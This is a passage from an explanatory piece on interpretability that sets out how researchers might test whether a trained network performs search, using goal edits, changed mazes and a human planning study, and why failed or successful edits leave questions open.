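The result for the distant target depends heavily on what else the network might be. Suppose half of the alternatives to search are networks that store predictions, as agent D does, and edits to them also work 70% of the time. If edits to the other half work 10% of the time, q is 0.4, and a success raises the probability of search only from 0.5 to 0.64. Testing new targets is a good way to rule out stored moves and stored scores, but ruling out agent D requires a different test.

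### Better tests

Researchers could learn more from a goal edit by combining several tests:

- *New targets.* Aim the network at goals that it never had in training and that lie far from its usual route.
- *More computing time.* Let the network run for longer before it acts. A search held back by an outdated estimate may then find the new goal, whereas looking up a stored move gains nothing from the delay. As with the Sokoban network's thinking steps, though, an improvement is not proof of search.
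- *Edits at random places.* Make edits of the same size elsewhere, with the same amount of tuning or training. If they work equally well, the original location was nothing special.
- *Changed surroundings.* After the edit, change which moves are possible and see whether the network takes a different route to the same goal.

Changing the surroundings distinguishes agent D from a planner. Putting D's reward on square 1 gives squares 2, 3 and 4 scores of 0.60, 0.34 and 0.15. If the passage between squares 1 and 2 is then closed and a new one is opened from square 5 to square 1, the only way to reach square 1 from square 3 is to go right, through squares 4 and 5.

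D still goes left, because its stored visits describe the old layout and 0.60 is higher than 0.15. At square 2 it finds the passage closed, returns to square 3, and goes left again. It reaches the goal only if it starts on square 5, next to the new passage. Agent A has an up-to-date map, so it goes right from square 3 and reaches the goal in three steps.

Researchers should test the agent before it has a chance to relearn. Suppose D wandered at random around the new layout long enough to replace its stored visits, stopping only at square 1. Squares 2 to 5 would then score 0.30, 0.34, 0.44 and 0.65, and D would go right as well.

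The maze network receives the whole maze as input at every step and was trained on many different layouts, so it already handles new walls to some extent. This is evidence against it relying on a fixed set of stored routes, but it could still be using a method like filling in dead ends, which also responds to the current walls.

### The same test on people

A 2017 study, which shared several researchers with the maze simulation with stored visits, applied this kind of test to people. The first experiment's analysis included 58 people, who played games with two chains of three pictures. Each chain ended in a reward, and the players learned which starting picture led to the larger reward. They then saw only the middle and final pictures, where something had changed.

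In some games, the rewards at the two ends had swapped. In others, the connections had swapped, so each middle picture now led to the end of the other chain. Either change made the other starting picture the better choice. The players did not see the starting pictures again until the final question, so they had to combine what they had learned at different times.

Someone who plans with an up-to-date map should adapt equally well to new rewards and new connections. Someone who relies on stored visits should adapt only to new rewards, and someone who relies only on stored scores should adapt to neither.

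The players did not fit any of these descriptions. They changed their preferences more after the rewards swapped than after the connections swapped, but in both cases they changed them far more than in games where nothing had changed. They also answered more slowly when the connections were different, which would make sense if they were doing extra planning.

The greater difficulty of learning new connections than new rewards does not explain the results. The second experiment tested this with 88 people who chose routes through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, only the rewards changed, but the change made a different choice best in one of the middle rooms. Stored visits fail here too, because they reflect the person's old choices. People adapted about as poorly as they did to new connections.

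A mixture of planning and stored visits fitted the behaviour better than either alone, but the researchers could not tell how people combine the two. A person might use both when choosing, or might mentally replay past experiences beforehand to update the stored visits.

Trained networks could easily be mixtures as well. If so, neither one successful route nor one failure would establish whether a network uses search. The difference between success rates after new rewards and after new connections is more informative than either rate alone.

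### Why a failed edit does not refute search

In the illustrative table, a failed edit lowers the probability of search to 0.33 or 0.25. But those figures assume that researchers usually edit the right variable in the right way. If researchers are much less confident that they have done so, the chance of success might be only 0.3 in a network that searches and 0.2 in one that doesn't. A failed edit would then lower the probability of search only from 0.5 to 0.47.

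An edit can fail even if the network searches. The weights may fix the goal, unedited copies of the search may outweigh the edited one, or an outdated estimate may still favour the old goal.

The test with changed surroundings can mislead in the same way. If agent A's map still shows the old surroundings, A will walk left from square 3 just as D does, even though A is planning. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the network represents the change.

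A failed edit is more informative if similar edits work for other targets, because the researchers then know they are changing a variable the network uses. If the edit works for every nearby target and fails for every distant one, the network is more likely to be using heuristics, but it might instead be searching only a few steps ahead.

### What remains open after every test

Suppose a network passes all four tests. Two kinds of uncertainty remain, and only one of them is a problem for retargeting.

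The harmless kind concerns what to call search. For example, an agent E has a map of the row and gives the goal a score of 1 and all the other squares a score of 0. Then, in each round, it sets the score of each square except the goal to 0.9 times the highest score among that square's neighbours in the previous round. After the last round, it steps to the neighbouring square with the highest score.

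In the changed layout, with the goal at square 1, square 5 scores 0.9 after one round and square 4 scores 0.81 after two. So from square 3, E favors neither direction after one round, but after two rounds it moves right. E can handle new targets and new passages, and it works better with more computing time.

E never considers a whole route. One engineer might say that it searches, because it compares neighbouring squares in every round and the result is the best route, while another might say that it only updates a list of scores and then follows the same rule as agent B. They would make the same predictions for every goal and layout, so no goal edit could settle their disagreement, and either of them could retarget E without settling it.

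The other uncertainty is how the network will behave in cases nobody has tried. It could pass every test using stored answers that happen to cover the tested goals and layouts, then fail on the next one. Matching its activations to a search algorithm would not rule this out if any alignment map were allowed, because some map would fit almost any network that behaves correctly. Researchers would need to understand how the network computes its answers well enough to predict what it will do with an untested goal.
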